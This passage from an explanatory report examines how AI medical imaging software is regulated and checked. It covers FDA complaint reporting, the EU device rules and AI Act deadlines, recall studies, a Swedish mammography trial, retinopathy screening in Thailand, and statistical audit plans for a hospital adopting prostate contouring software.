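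A second reporting system for medical imaging software would cost money and could repeat work without finding more errors. A program that only sharpens images also needs less scrutiny than one that outlines a radiotherapy target. The Health Innovation Alliance, which includes patient advocates and health care providers, asks for requirements to be proportionate to risk. Delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients, though it concerns generative AI.

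A company can satisfy the existing rules mainly by counting complaints, which is a weakness because many errors may never lead to one. Suppose the prostate software makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 scans. Specialists notice 30, correct them as part of their normal work and complain about one. The other ten go unnoticed into treatment plans. The company records one problem per 1,000 scans, when the real rate is 40. Ten unnoticed errors is a plausible number, because doctors in the bladder study by Guberina and colleagues left much of the software's error uncorrected.

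The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change how companies report harm. It says the current form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI, such as drift. Better categories would help investigators sort the reports they receive, but they would not reveal errors that nobody noticed. To find those errors, specialists have to outline a random sample of scans independently. The FDA could require this for higher-risk software under its existing quality rules. It would still have to decide whether the hospitals, which hold the scans, or the companies, which sell the software, should pay the specialists.

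### Two sets of European rules

In the European Union, the prostate software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The company submits technical documents and a clinical evaluation to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to review such material. The company must also monitor the product after sale. It can use data from an equivalent device to support its case, but the CE mark does not depend on a predicate device as 510(k) clearance does.

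The AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI devices, including rules on training data, event logs, human oversight and accuracy. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. Under the MDR, the maker of the prostate software must show that its drafts are safe and accurate enough for their intended use, but neither the MDR nor the AI Act sets a minimum Dice score. The AI Act would also require the company to examine whether its training scans represent the patients, and to design the software so that a specialist can override it.

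Legislators postponed these requirements in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July. In early December 2026 the position was:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Already applies |
| AI Act, most provisions | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
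| AI Act, high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned |

Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. A hospital buying a CE-marked product today cannot assume that it meets the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

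Companies must satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law until the European Commission lifts the AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, which the amendment lets it do. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe objects that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not. It wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

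A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and device makers would save money by avoiding them. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

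### Recalls as a measure of error

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's records for recalls among 950 authorized AI devices. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delayed or lost functions caused 44.

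Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance. One device can account for many events, and only about 3.4% of all devices had a recall in their first year. Another 3.1% had their first recall in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly rate of first recalls therefore fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then 0.9%, so first recalls were most common in the first year after clearance.

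Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and year of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private ones. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too fast. Public companies may also have more recalls because they sell to more hospitals, which gives more people a chance to find each fault. The study did not adjust for how much hospitals used each device.

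A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 1.39 for devices with missing information about clinical studies (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). For devices with reports of incorrect use, it was 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71).

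Both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with either an increased risk or no effect. This study does not independently confirm the earlier one, because both used the 2024 version of the FDA's list of AI devices. The studies cannot establish that missing evidence causes recalls, but missing evidence is still a reason for a hospital to test a device more thoroughly.

Recalls are a poor measure of how often software makes errors, partly because they don't account for how much people use each product. Crash reports on self-driving cars have the same problem. A program that makes a serious error on one scan in 1,000 makes 1,000 serious errors in a million scans. A program that makes a serious error on one scan in 20 makes only 100 in 2,000 scans, so it is less likely to be recalled even though its error rate is fifty times as high.

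A recall also usually requires a recognisable defect. If the instructions state that a network misses 10% of small tumours, and it does, the product is working as described and its misses are not grounds for a recall. When an outline leaves out part of a tumour, the cancer may return years later, and doctors may never connect the recurrence with the software. Some recalls have nothing to do with a network's accuracy. Of the 182 events, 14 were for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. Lee, Kramer and colleagues also note that they could not count software updates that fixed a problem but were not labelled as recalls.

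### What a randomized trial adds

The best evidence about how imaging software affects patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk mammograms.

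Screening with the software found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. To calculate these rates, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed, so they followed the women until the next screening and recorded interval cancers, those diagnosed in between. Earlier results from the trial had shown that screening with the software required 44% fewer readings.

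There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not prove that the software prevents interval cancers, but a large increase is unlikely. Even with about 53,000 women, each group had fewer than 100 interval cancers.

A test on stored images could not have produced this result, because it can measure the software's accuracy but not how radiologists respond to its marks or what they would have found without them. Random assignment also makes the comparison fair, because the two groups are alike, apart from chance differences, in age, health, scanner and even factors that nobody recorded.

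The trial tested one cancer-detection product used with radiologists. It does not show that the software could read mammograms alone, or that its outlines would be accurate enough for treatment. A trial of the prostate software could assign patients to outlines drafted by the software or drawn by hand. It could then compare the dose to each organ, using outlines from specialists who did not know which method had produced the plan. Such a trial could be much smaller, because dose differs in every patient while interval cancers are rare.

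### Eye screening in Thailand

Software can also fail because of the conditions in which people use it. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness, was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken.

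In its first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because their quality was too poor to assess. Nurses had to tell the affected patients to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and the trip could mean missing a day's work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each image had to go to a remote computer.

Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but a test that leaves out rejected images overstates how useful a system is. If the network accepts 79% of images and is right on 90% of those, it gives a correct answer for only 71% of all images. Better lighting could have made many of the rejected images usable without retraining the network.

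The system could still be useful despite these problems. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a later test on more than 7,600 patients in Thailand, in which the system detected 91% of those who needed referral, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the same images. A hospital should time the whole process, including uploads and retakes, before judging how useful the software is.

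### Accepting and auditing a product

When the prostate software reaches a hospital, the hospital first checks whether its own patients fit the software's intended use. For example, metal hip implants cause streaks on CT scans, and the company may have left such scans out of its tests. The hospital also asks for the version number, the change control plan and separate results for each make of scanner.

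The hospital then decides what counts as a serious error before seeing any results. The radiotherapy margin described earlier was 5 to 6 mm at the back of the prostate, so the hospital might count any edge there that is more than 5 mm out of place. It should also count a rejected scan or an organ missing from the segmentation.

For the local test, the hospital takes consecutive recent patients, so that nobody can leave out the difficult ones. Two specialists outline each scan without seeing the draft, which also reveals how closely they agree with each other. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that the software makes serious errors on at most 5% of patients, it can choose between several plans:

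| Patients tested | Serious errors allowed | Chance that a product with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Under the shortest plan, the hospital would reject a good product almost half the time, so it chooses a sample of 124 patients. That sample may include only six men with hip implants, which is too few to support a claim about how the product performs for them. The hospital can collect more scans from such men or keep outlining their scans by hand. A small hospital could pool its test data with other hospitals that use the same scanner and settings.

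If the software passes, a few specialists at the hospital start using it and correct every draft outline. The hospital records how long they take and compares a sample of the corrected outlines with outlines drawn independently. If large errors remain after correction, the specialists may need more time or training, or the treatment margins may need to be wider. The approval depends on this review, so the hospital should not shorten it just because the drafts look good.

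Every three months, the hospital audits 60 randomly chosen patients. A specialist outlines each scan without seeing either the draft or the corrected version, then compares both with the new outline. The drafts show whether the software has got worse, and the corrected versions show what reached the patients. The hospital stops using the software if three or more of the 60 drafts contain a serious error. How well this rule works depends on the true error rate:

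| True rate of serious errors | Chance that one audit stops the software | Chance that at least one of four audits does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 58% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The rule rarely stops a good product and nearly always catches a tenfold increase in errors at the next audit. Because one audit could easily miss a fivefold increase, the hospital also tracks the software's inputs and outputs every week, using the methods described earlier for drift.

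A hospital should stop using the software without waiting for an audit if a serious error gets past the specialist and into a patient's treatment. It should also pause use when there is a new software version, scanner or scan setting, until it has repeated a short test. After a stop, the hospital rechecks the outlines of patients treated since the last good audit, starting with those whose treatment it can still correct. It also reports the fault to the company and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.

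The hospital resumes using the software only when it knows the cause of the problem and the repaired version has passed tests on new cases. Until then, specialists have to draw every outline by hand. That can more than double the turnaround time, as at the Mayo Clinic, and a hospital that has cut staff because the software made the work faster will find it hard to follow its own rule for when to stop using it.
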